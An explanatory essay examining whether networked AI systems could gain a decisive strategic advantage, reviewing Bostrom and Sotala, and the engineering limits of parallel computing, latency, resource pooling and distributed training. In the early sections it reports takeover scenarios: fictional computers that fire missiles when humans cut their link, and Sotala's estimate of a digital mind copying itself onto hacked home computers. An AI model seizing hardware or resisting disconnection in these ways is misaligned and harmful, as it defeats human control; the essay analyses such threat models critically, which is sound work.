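# Would linking AI systems together give one of them a decisive advantage in data, storage and computing power?

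## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that separate AI systems could join into one, because the computers they run on can exchange data. In their view, the combined system would have the data, storage and computing power of all its parts, and so would be more capable than anything outside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether linking could give an AI system such a lead depends partly on engineering, but also on economics and politics, since somebody has to assemble these resources and rivals may assemble their own.

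The strongest version of the claim requires only a group of AI systems to be linked, not all of them. The argument is roughly that digital systems can copy themselves exactly, exchange information much faster than people can, and pursue one goal without conflict over it. A linked group therefore avoids most of the losses that slow down a large human organisation, and becomes more capable as it adds machines, data and models. If a competitor builds a better system, the group can absorb that too. On this view, the group eventually gets so far ahead that no outsider can catch up, and it can use part of its advantage to stay ahead.

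Andrew Trask (2026) defends the absorption argument in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. Trask compares AI companies to the makers of mainframe computers, arguing that whenever somebody built a stronger mainframe, the early internet absorbed it and became stronger too. But Trask expects a shared network that nobody owns and whose members can withdraw at any moment. The same technical premise can therefore support a forecast that one overwhelming power will emerge or that no such power can last, depending on who controls the links.

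### Where the idea comes from

The idea appeared in fiction first. In Fredric Brown's short story *Answer* (1954), an engineer throws a switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine with the knowledge of all the galaxies. A colleague asks the machine whether there is a God. It answers, "Yes, now there is a God." When the engineer leaps to turn it off, lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

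In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, an American computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two governments let the machines connect. The computers soon exchange scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for either side to follow. When the leaders cut the line, the computers fire nuclear missiles until the leaders restore it. SF Encyclopedia lists the novel among stories of huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". That power came from the missiles, which the governments had handed over before they linked the computers.

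In his early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that "an ensemble of networked computers" could be one. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can.

Kaj Sotala (2012) gave a fuller inventory in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. It covers what might let a mind running on a computer accumulate more "optimization power" than humans have, meaning a general ability to achieve goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as on intelligence. The hardware advantages are faster step-by-step processing and more parallel processing. The self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and motivation that the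 mind can edit. The co-operative advantages matter most for linking: a digital mind can copy itself, its copies can share one set of goals and so have no reason to defect, similar minds misunderstand each other less, and one mind's skills can pass to the rest. Sotala also counted human handicaps, such as biased reasoning, but left open how far anyone could realise these advantages. Copying requires enough hardware to run the copies, and most of the other items require minds that are easy to modify.

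Two years later Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the list its best-known form, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. It has five hardware items:

- speed of the computing elements (about 2 billion cycles a second in a microprocessor, against a peak of about 200 in a neuron)
- speed of internal communication
- number of computing elements, since a computer can fill a warehouse and draw on remote capacity through cables
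- storage capacity
- reliability, lifespan and the number of sensors

The five software items are ease of editing, ease of copying, co-ordination of goals among copies, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms. To illustrate memory sharing, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since made a similar argument about copies. But Bostrom adds that direct memory transfer needs a standard format, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences.

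Both lists compare machines with people. John Danaher's commentary on Sotala for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, calls the underlying idea the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and also describes advantages over humans. But a rival AI also has fast chips and can copy itself. Of Bostrom's ten items, the number of computing elements and the amount of storage would most obviously distinguish one AI from another, which is presumably why the claim about linking relies so heavily on pooled resources.

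The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines the third form, collective superintelligence, as many smaller intellects whose combined performance, over many very general domains, far exceeds that of every cognitive system existing today. Because this definition uses today's systems for comparison, a network could meet it in the future and still have equally capable competitors.

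Linking AI systems most directly produces the collective form of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out two drawbacks of this form. The task has to break into parts that can run side by side, and communication between the parts takes effort. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually build the others, so a collective might design a mind of higher quality even if it was not one itself.

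Recent versions of the claim start from language models. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers and reviewing every change to its code. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel says the collective advantages of AIs come from being digital and have nothing to do with raw IQ.

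Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a key safety problem is that simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that no member has. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and add that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

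### Four steps

For linking to produce an unmatched lead, four things have to be true:

1. Separate systems can join.
2. The joined resources can serve one task.
3. More resources yield more capability.
4. The resulting lead outruns rivals and lasts.

In Brown's story, an engineer gets all four by throwing a switch. Outside fiction, joining systems already requires consent and compatibility. A reader of Trask's post asked what would happen if the companies behind closed models forbade customers to blend them with others. Bostrom's condition about formats is a similar obstacle, but a technical one. Tomašev and colleagues expect common protocols to make connections easy, but they write that the network will stay sparse if deploying agents remains expensive.

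An old estimate shows how easy it is to overlook the second step. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked home computers, assuming that the mind needs 10 trillion operations a second, that home computers have become a hundred times faster, and that the mind can capture no more machines than the best malware authors of the time. The largest such network Sotala cites had 350,000 machines, or about 29 per copy. Each copy would therefore have to be split across about 29 homes and exchange intermediate results over home internet connections. The estimate adds up the machines' computing power without allowing for any loss from this communication.

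On the third step, Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If returns diminish so sharply that steady gains in capability need exponentially growing computing power, progress is slow, but if capability grows in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially too. They think a definitive answer is impossible at present. The evidence from human institutions is discouraging but weak. A participant in Grace's reading group compared four lists of major advances with the number of scientists, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count was informal, and if the second explanation is right, better links between scientists would not have helped much.

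The fourth step concerns rivals' systems as well as one's own, and it is in tension with the first, because whatever makes linking cheap and standard for one group does the same for its competitors. A lasting lead therefore needs something that rivals cannot copy or buy, such as scarce chips or secret methods. Sotala thought coalitions might keep each other in check for a time, until something broke the balance.

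### What a model is, and how its computing work is counted

A *model* is a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one *token* (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its *weights* (or parameters), the numbers, often many billions of them, that hold what the model has learned.

*Training* sets the weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, and computes the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the prediction better or worse, and by how much. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction, and repeats this a huge number of times. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file, which anyone who has it can copy. *Inference* means running the trained model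 to get answers. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, such as a search engine.

Engineers measure computing work in FLOP. One *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts often count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs very roughly a thousand trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training.

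### Three ways to link

"Linking AI systems" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Many computers can train one model together. In the simplest arrangement, each computer holds a copy of the weights and processes a different part of the text. The computers then average their gradients and apply the same update to their copies. This produces a single model trained on all of the text, but the computers have to exchange a lot of data throughout training.

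Existing models can exchange their learned weights or the internal states they compute while reading. Bostrom's memory sharing and Sotala's transfer of skills are examples. The Loughborough University release *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence is similar to that of Star Trek* describes another, a "Collective AI" proposed by Andrea Soltoggio and other researchers, in which units that keep learning would immediately share new knowledge across a network. Such exchanges are difficult because a number's meaning in one model generally doesn't carry over to a model with a different structure or training history.

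Running agents can exchange messages. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of agents that writes a financial report. A co-ordinating agent sends one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and another to analyse trends, then combines the results. Any two systems can work together like this, whoever built them, as long as they read each other's output. However, exchanging messages doesn't change any agent's weights, and an agent shares only what it puts into a message. *Superminds Test* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which a group shows collective intelligence only if it does better than its best member does alone.

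Trask's argument conflates these. It rests on combining the answers of several models, which often improves accuracy because different models make different mistakes and some cancel out. Trask then says that such a combination implicitly pools the models' data, computing power and algorithms, and concludes from scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate performance to resources) that the combination must win. But the familiar scaling laws describe what happens when more data and computing power go into training one model, and having ten models vote on an answer is not the same as giving one model ten times the training.

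### More in total, less per chip

A group has a *scale advantage* if it has more of a resource in total than others have. It has an *efficiency advantage* if it gets more useful output from each unit. Linking can bring the first while costing the second. Take some invented figures for a company with one data centre and a pool spread over many sites, where chips spend part of their time waiting for data from elsewhere:

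| | One data centre | Linked pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Useful work per chip per day | 100 units | 60 units |
| Total useful work per day | 1,000,000 units | 1,800,000 units |

The pool has three times as many chips as the company but does 1.8 times the work. If waiting cut the pool's output below about 33 units per chip, it would do less work than the company.

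The company can also catch up without buying anything, by improving its algorithms. Genewein and colleagues observe that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger stock of chips, and they estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the company improved at that pace while the pool stood still, it would catch up in a little over six months. But if the new methods became public, the pool could use them too, so the company's efficiency advantage would last about as long as it kept them secret. The pool's advantage in scale would last as long as chips were hard to get.

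Totals like these also depend on the assumption that all the chips can work on a task at once. Grace's notes give finding one fact on the internet as a counterexample. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would.

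## What is gained and lost when many computers share the work

The speed gained by sharing a job among many computers depends first on how much of the job must be done in sequence. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point at a conference in 1967, in reply to "prophets" who had argued for over a decade that only linked computers could bring significant advances. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions computers executed went on managing data. Programmers might halve that share, but very probably could not cut it to a third of its size. Since this work seemed to be sequential, a linked machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, however many processors did the rest.

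The paper contains no equation, but the formula that carries Amdahl's name is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes one machine an hour, and a fraction s of that hour is unavoidably sequential. The remaining fraction, 1 − s, divides evenly among n machines and so takes (1 − s)/n of an hour. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1% of a one-hour job is sequential, 10,000 machines can finish it in 0.01 + 0.000099 hours, a speed-up of about 99. A hundred machines would already give a speed-up of about 50, so the other 9,900 only double it. The speed-up can't exceed 100, however many machines are added.

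Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics simulations, using a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson attributed the difference to people running larger problems on larger machines. They simulate a beam or a fluid in finer detail, while loading the program takes about as long as before. So it makes more sense to hold the running time fixed than the problem size. If sequential work takes up a fraction s of the running time on a machine with n processors, a single processor would take s + n(1 − s) times as long to do the same job, and this ratio is the speed-up. With 1% sequential work and 10,000 machines, the speed-up is about 9,900.

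The two formulas are consistent but define s differently. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson's s is the sequential share of the running time on the parallel machine. On a single computer, the sequential part of that enlarged job would take only about a millionth of the time, and using that fraction as s in Amdahl's formula also gives 9,900.

Gustafson's reply applies when a bigger version of the problem is worth solving and the sequential part doesn't grow with it, as in testing more drug candidates or serving more customers. It doesn't help someone who needs one fixed answer sooner, such as the result of a calculation in which every step depends on the last. A linked group of AI systems might therefore do thousands of times as much work as one system but react to a single event only slightly faster.

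### When extra machines slow the work down

Both formulas leave out the overhead of coordination, which Amdahl had noticed in a small case. Two processors that share a memory need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switching between them. They deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at once.

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, put this cost into a formula in 1993, at first under the name "super serial" model and later as the Universal Scalability Law. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes it in this form, with n for the number of machines:

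speed-up = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

σ (sigma) measures *contention*, the time machines spend queueing for something they share. κ (kappa) measures *coherency*, the time they spend making their copies of the same data agree. In the worst case, every pair of machines has to communicate. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. As n grows, the κ term eventually outweighs everything else, and the speed-up peaks at n = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's, with σ in place of s.

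The table compares the three laws. The value of κ in the last column is invented, and small.

| Machines | Amdahl, 1% sequential | Gustafson, 1% sequential | Gunther, σ = 1%, κ = one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 990,000 | 1 |

In Gunther's column, speed peaks at about 1,000 machines. Ten thousand machines do the job no faster than 100, and a million do it no faster than one.

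Which column applies depends on the task. Gunther lists parallel text search and read-only queries as tasks with neither kind of slowdown, since the machines don't have to keep track of one another's work. The worst cases are tasks that change shared data, such as online booking, where every machine needs the same record of which seats are left. AI work covers the same range. Computers that train one model together have to keep their weights in sync, while agents that answer unrelated questions hardly need to communicate. Gunther also compares the coherency term to Brooks's law, the principle that adding people to a late software project delays it further.

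The law doesn't give a general maximum size for a pool, though, because σ and κ come from fitting the formula to measurements of a particular system. In *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability*, Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette timed a sorting program on clusters of rented computers. From the first measurements, the formula predicted a peak at 48 machines. When they added measurements from larger clusters, the peak moved to 95 machines and was about 30% higher. The decline did come, but later than the early data had predicted. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), hardly anyone except Gunther has studied what happens beyond the peak. Engineers can also lower κ, for example by arranging machines in groups so that most pairs never have to communicate.

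Some clusters in the sorting experiment seemed to gain extra speed, with ten machines doing more than ten times the work of one. The effect disappeared when Gunther and colleagues switched from machines with one disk to machines with four, so it probably came from a bottleneck that hurt the smallest clusters most. Real gains of this kind may exist in special cases. Köppeler, Pacut and colleagues redesigned the part of the Linux operating system that sorts network traffic, and report a 220-fold speed-up on real firewall data with 32 processor cores. But they also made the underlying program several times faster, so the cores alone may not account for the whole speed-up.

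### Why distance matters

Machines that share work have to wait for each other's messages, and how long they wait depends on two properties of the connection. *Bandwidth* is how much data it carries per second. *Latency* is how long even a tiny message takes to arrive. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. Splitting it across ten such connections cuts this to 80 seconds, but the extra connections don't make a one-word message cross the Atlantic any faster.

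Bandwidth has improved much faster than latency. David Patterson's *Latency Lags Bandwith* (2004) compares products from the previous 20 to 25 years and finds that the bandwidth of processors and networks improved 1,000 to 2,000 times, but their latency improved only 20 to 40 times. A buyer can always increase bandwidth by adding more chips or cables in parallel, but distance sets a minimum delay because no signal can travel faster than light.

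Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, according to *cISP* (2018), or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. Northern Virginia and London are about 5,900 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply need at least 59 milliseconds through a perfectly straight fibre. In June 2025 Microsoft measured a median round trip of 79 milliseconds between its data centres there. The round trip from Virginia took 165 milliseconds to Japan and 223 to Southeast Asia. An H100 chip could perform roughly 80 trillion operations in the 79 milliseconds before a reply arrived from London.

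Spending money can reduce network delays somewhat. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2015) found that, on the public internet, a test message and its reply typically took 3.2 times as long as light would need in a vacuum, and fetching the text of a web page took 35 times as long as light would. Much of the delay came from indirect cable routes and repeated exchanges between computers before and during a transfer, not from limited bandwidth. Microsoft's transatlantic link takes only about twice as long as light would in a vacuum.

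A company can also replace glass fibre with hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air and cuts latency by about a third. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), Microsoft already uses it in some regions and is installing it more widely. On the Virginia–London route, it would lower the minimum latency from 59 to about 40 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum would take almost exactly as long, so further spending could not lower it much.

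The time lost to latency depends on how often machines need replies. If a job needs a million replies from across the Atlantic, one after another, it spends about 22 hours waiting, whatever the bandwidth. A job that sends off one large file and gets one back loses almost no time to latency, which is why methods for training a model across distant sites try to exchange updates less often. *Latency Lags Bandwith* also recommends keeping copies of data nearby, or guessing what a program will need and fetching it early. But keeping copies consistent takes communication, which can raise the coherency term in Gunther's formula.

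### Where pooling makes each machine more productive

Pooling can also raise the output of each machine, most simply by using machines that would otherwise sit idle. If an office in London and one in Sydney each need 100 computers during their working day and none at night, one set of 100 can nearly serve both. A data centre that trains models around the clock gains nothing this way, because its machines have no idle time.

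Running language models offers another gain, which comes from handling requests in *batches*. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single request this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip works on many requests together, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds per request:

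| Requests in the batch | Time for one token each | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 10.1 ms |
| 50 | 15 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 500 | 60 ms | 0.12 ms |
| 5,000 | 510 ms | 0.102 ms |

Processing 50 requests at once instead of one makes the chip more than thirty times as productive. Increasing the batch from 500 to 5,000 saves only another 15% and makes every user wait more than eight times as long for each token. Services with few simultaneous requests would therefore gain a lot by joining up, but a service that already fills its batches would gain very little.

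Users can also share reserves. If 100 users each need an average of 100 units of computing, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings around the average) of 10, then covering two standard deviations above the average takes 120 units per user, or 12,000 in total. If their demands vary independently, one user's peak often coincides with another's lull, so they can share a smaller reserve. Their combined demand averages 10,000 units, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared individual deviations, √(100 × 10²) = 100. Covering two standard deviations above this average takes 10,200 units. Sharing therefore reduces the reserve from 2,000 units to 200 and the total capacity by 15%.

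The general result comes from *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979), which deals with businesses that hold stock in several places. If n sources of demand are independent and equally variable, pooling them cuts the cost of uncertainty by a factor of √n, which is ten in this case.

Eppen also showed that the benefit shrinks when demands rise and fall together. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.1 between any two users raises the pooled reserve from 200 units to about 660. If all the users peak at the same moment, the reserve returns to 2,000 units and pooling saves nothing. This matters for computing because many users' demand rises at once during office hours.

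Pooling also saves less when extreme peaks in demand are more common. In *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, Bimpikis and Markakis replaced Eppen's bell curve with distributions that have more very large values. With a tail exponent of 1.5, pooling 100 sources would cut costs by a factor of about 4.6 instead of ten. Their data come from books, films and shoes, and demand for computing may behave differently. They also point out that Eppen assumed it costs nothing extra to serve distant customers from a central stock. With computers, serving distant users also adds latency.

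Large cloud companies already get most of these gains because they run many customers' work on the same machines. Suppose there are 100 separate pools like the one above, each with 100 users and 10,200 units, for a total of 1,020,000 units. If they merged and all demands were still independent, they would need 1,002,000 units. That saves less than 2%, compared with the 15% that the users saved by forming the pools. Small operators therefore have more to gain from linking than large ones do, but much of that gain would only bring them up to the efficiency a large cloud company already has.

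## Training one model on computers in many places

Training is the hardest kind of AI work to spread over distant computers, because every copy of the model has to incorporate what the others have learned. In the simplest method, *data parallelism*, the computers hold identical copies of the weights and average their gradients. For each update, the training program splits a *batch* of text among the computers. A batch for a large model can contain tens of millions of tokens.

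Suppose one computer calculates from its part of the batch that a certain weight should be lowered by 0.02, and another calculates 0.04 from its part. After exchanging gradients, both lower the weight by the average, 0.03, just as a single computer would if it had processed both parts. Splitting the batch therefore doesn't make the model worse. But the computers have to send each other a lot of data, because a gradient contains one number for every weight and so takes up about as much space as the model.

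Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) how long exchanging gradients would take over home internet connections. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights whose training took about 235,000 updates. If each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, a connection that carries 60 megabits a second needs about eight days to send one gradient and receive the average. The whole run would take about 5,000 years. Adding more computers wouldn't shorten this, since each would still have to exchange a gradient of the same size.

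### Exchanging less

The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each participant trains its own copy of the model alone for a fixed number of updates, called *inner steps*. The participants then combine their results in one *outer step* and start the next round from the same weights.

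The outer step uses the distance each copy has moved. If θ (theta) stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights that M participants have at the end of it, the average movement is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer step also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this produces much better models than plain averaging does.

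The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart during the inner steps. But DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in performance with up to 500 inner steps. Using 500 steps cuts the data exchanged by a factor of 500, which would reduce the 5,000 years of communication in Epoch AI's example to ten. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. This avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round and keeps much of the remaining communication from delaying training.

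Participants can also make each message smaller. *Quantisation* stores each number less precisely, so using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the message to a quarter of its size. *Sparsification* sends only the largest changes and leaves out most of the numbers. Alone, this would lose small changes that always point the same way, so programs use *error feedback*: each participant keeps a record of what it has not sent and adds it to the next round's changes. If the cut-off is 1 and a weight needs to change by 0.3 every round, the participant sends nothing for three rounds, then sends the accumulated change of 1.2 in the fourth.

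Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combine all of these methods. In each round, a participant computes

message = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

new e = βe + Δ − message

Here Δ is the participant's own movement, e is the record of unsent changes, and β (0.95 in their run) makes old entries fade slowly. Top-k picks the largest changes and Q rounds them. From every block of 4,096 weights, the program selects 64 changes and sends each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit label giving its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. The participants also exchange messages only once every 30 inner steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data-parallel training.

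### Covenant-72B

With this method, the company Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100, could join and leave at will, so the participants used data-centre equipment rather than home computers. At least 70 of them took part during the run, but each round used updates from at most 20.

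Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024. However, 70 seconds seems too short for the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues assume. By the arithmetic above, each participant's message is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The participants presumably had faster connections.

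The table compares the finished model with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion weights) | Llama 2 (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
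| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Training over the internet clearly didn't ruin the model. But Lidin and colleagues call the comparisons "not fully controlled", since the models differ in their training text and in other details. They attribute the lower scores mainly to such differences, which could equally explain the higher ones. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B benefited from almost three more years of progress in choosing training text. A fair test would train the same model on the same text in one data centre.

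Letting strangers join also creates a risk, because some may send faulty or copied updates. In this run a checking program applied participants' updates to small samples of text and measured how far each one reduced the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. It lowered participants' scores if their updates helped more with random text than with the text they were supposed to have trained on. On average about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the program used about 17, so nearly a third of the submitted work was wasted. Part of this surplus was deliberate, so that someone could immediately replace a participant who dropped out.

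### Splitting the model itself

Every participant in Covenant-72B needed enough memory for the entire model, which rules out most privately owned machines. The alternative is *model parallelism*, in which each computer holds only part of the model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes three forms of it:

- In *pipeline parallelism*, each computer holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the computer with the next layers.
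- In *tensor parallelism*, several computers share the multiplications within a layer. They have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so in practice this works only between chips with very fast connections.
- In *expert parallelism*, which suits models made of many specialised parts, different computers hold different parts and a small program decides which ones handle each token.

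Pipelines are the most practical of these over the internet, but their intermediate results are large. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a model in which each passage of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at every handover. That is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second.

They solved this by restricting what each layer of the language model may add to the running total of the layers' outputs. About 51 numbers per token are then enough to reconstruct all 5,120, which makes the messages 100 times smaller. Several computers hold copies of each group of layers, and these copies average 5% of their weights every 20 updates, in the background, so no computer has to wait.

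Using this system, the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines in total, most with consumer graphics cards, but only about 60 ran at any one time, and they handled only the middle layers. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last layers, which accounted for about 30% of the pool's computing power, and some of the middle layers.

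The pool processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100 chips training a similar model. Above the minimum speed for joining, faster connections did not increase the amount of work a machine completed. Latency seemed to matter more. Machines with the shortest delays completed 98 small batches a minute and those with the longest completed 58, although the machines with short delays also tended to have better chips.

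Avraham and colleagues also compared the model with one trained on a dedicated cluster, and found that the cluster model had a slightly lower loss. But the cluster model had the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, and was trained for less than half as many updates. The comparison therefore tests the effect of unreliable machines, and doesn't measure any loss of quality from the compression.

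The run had no shortage of willing contributors. Clients at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and two-thirds of them never got in, mostly because the run was full. Adding copies of the same layers makes them harder to keep in agreement, and Pluralis also held back its own machines for this reason. The last group of layers slowed the entire pipeline, but the team chose not to add computers there because it expected slower learning to outweigh the extra speed.

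### When machines fail

In conventional training, one failed chip can stop all the others, even inside a single data centre. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If each chip failed only once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million would have a failure every 26 seconds.

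Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo deals with this by dividing the chips into groups that never wait for one another. Once enough groups are ready, a central program collects a fragment of the model's weights from each, waiting briefly for slower groups if there is time to spare. It combines the fragments, giving more influence to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A group that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

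*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) reports that with frequent failures, chips using its method spend 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 27% for conventional data parallelism that stops completely at each failure. Both figures come from simulations of 1.2 million chips, while the team physically used around a thousand. The fairer comparison is with a conventional system that can carry on with the remaining chips, which reaches 58% under the same conditions. The reduction in required bandwidth between eight data centres, from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second, was also simulated.

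In real training runs, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. These connections are much faster than a home user's, but large data centres can get them without building a new network.

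### One owner and its own fibre

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between one organisation that trains a model across several sites and a community that pools its computers over the internet. The methods overlap, but the organisation can lay its own cables, in which case it may not need DiLoCo.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case, a training run that needs 10 gigawatts of electricity. That is enough to power about 3.7 million chips, but more than any single American site could easily supply. Epoch AI therefore imagines 23 data centres connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre in the eastern half of the country, located near gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

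The design uses ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange of gradients after every batch. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which requires about 1.8 million updates. Each update can take about 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows another 5% for the network, or roughly a quarter of a second per update. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which a link carrying 6 petabits a second can transmit in about 190 milliseconds. The exchange therefore fits within the 5% allowance, and the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

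Such a network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million would pay for laying the fibre and most of the rest for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the computers at least $150 billion more. The network would add less than 1% to the construction cost.

On a good business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same gradient would take 32 hours to send. Crossing an ocean would be difficult even with dedicated cables. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits a second in total. If the owner could use all of it, each exchange would take almost six seconds, which would more than double the time per update unless the sites exchanged gradients less often.

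A company that can afford the data centres can join them across a continent for very little extra money, without changing the training method. Nvidia has already tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, although the distances are not public.

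Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get the power. Many sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software. A single campus can also run any training method that works across several, but the reverse isn't true. If a better method turned out to need much more communication, the owner of the 23 sites would be at a disadvantage.

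### Limits on adding more machines

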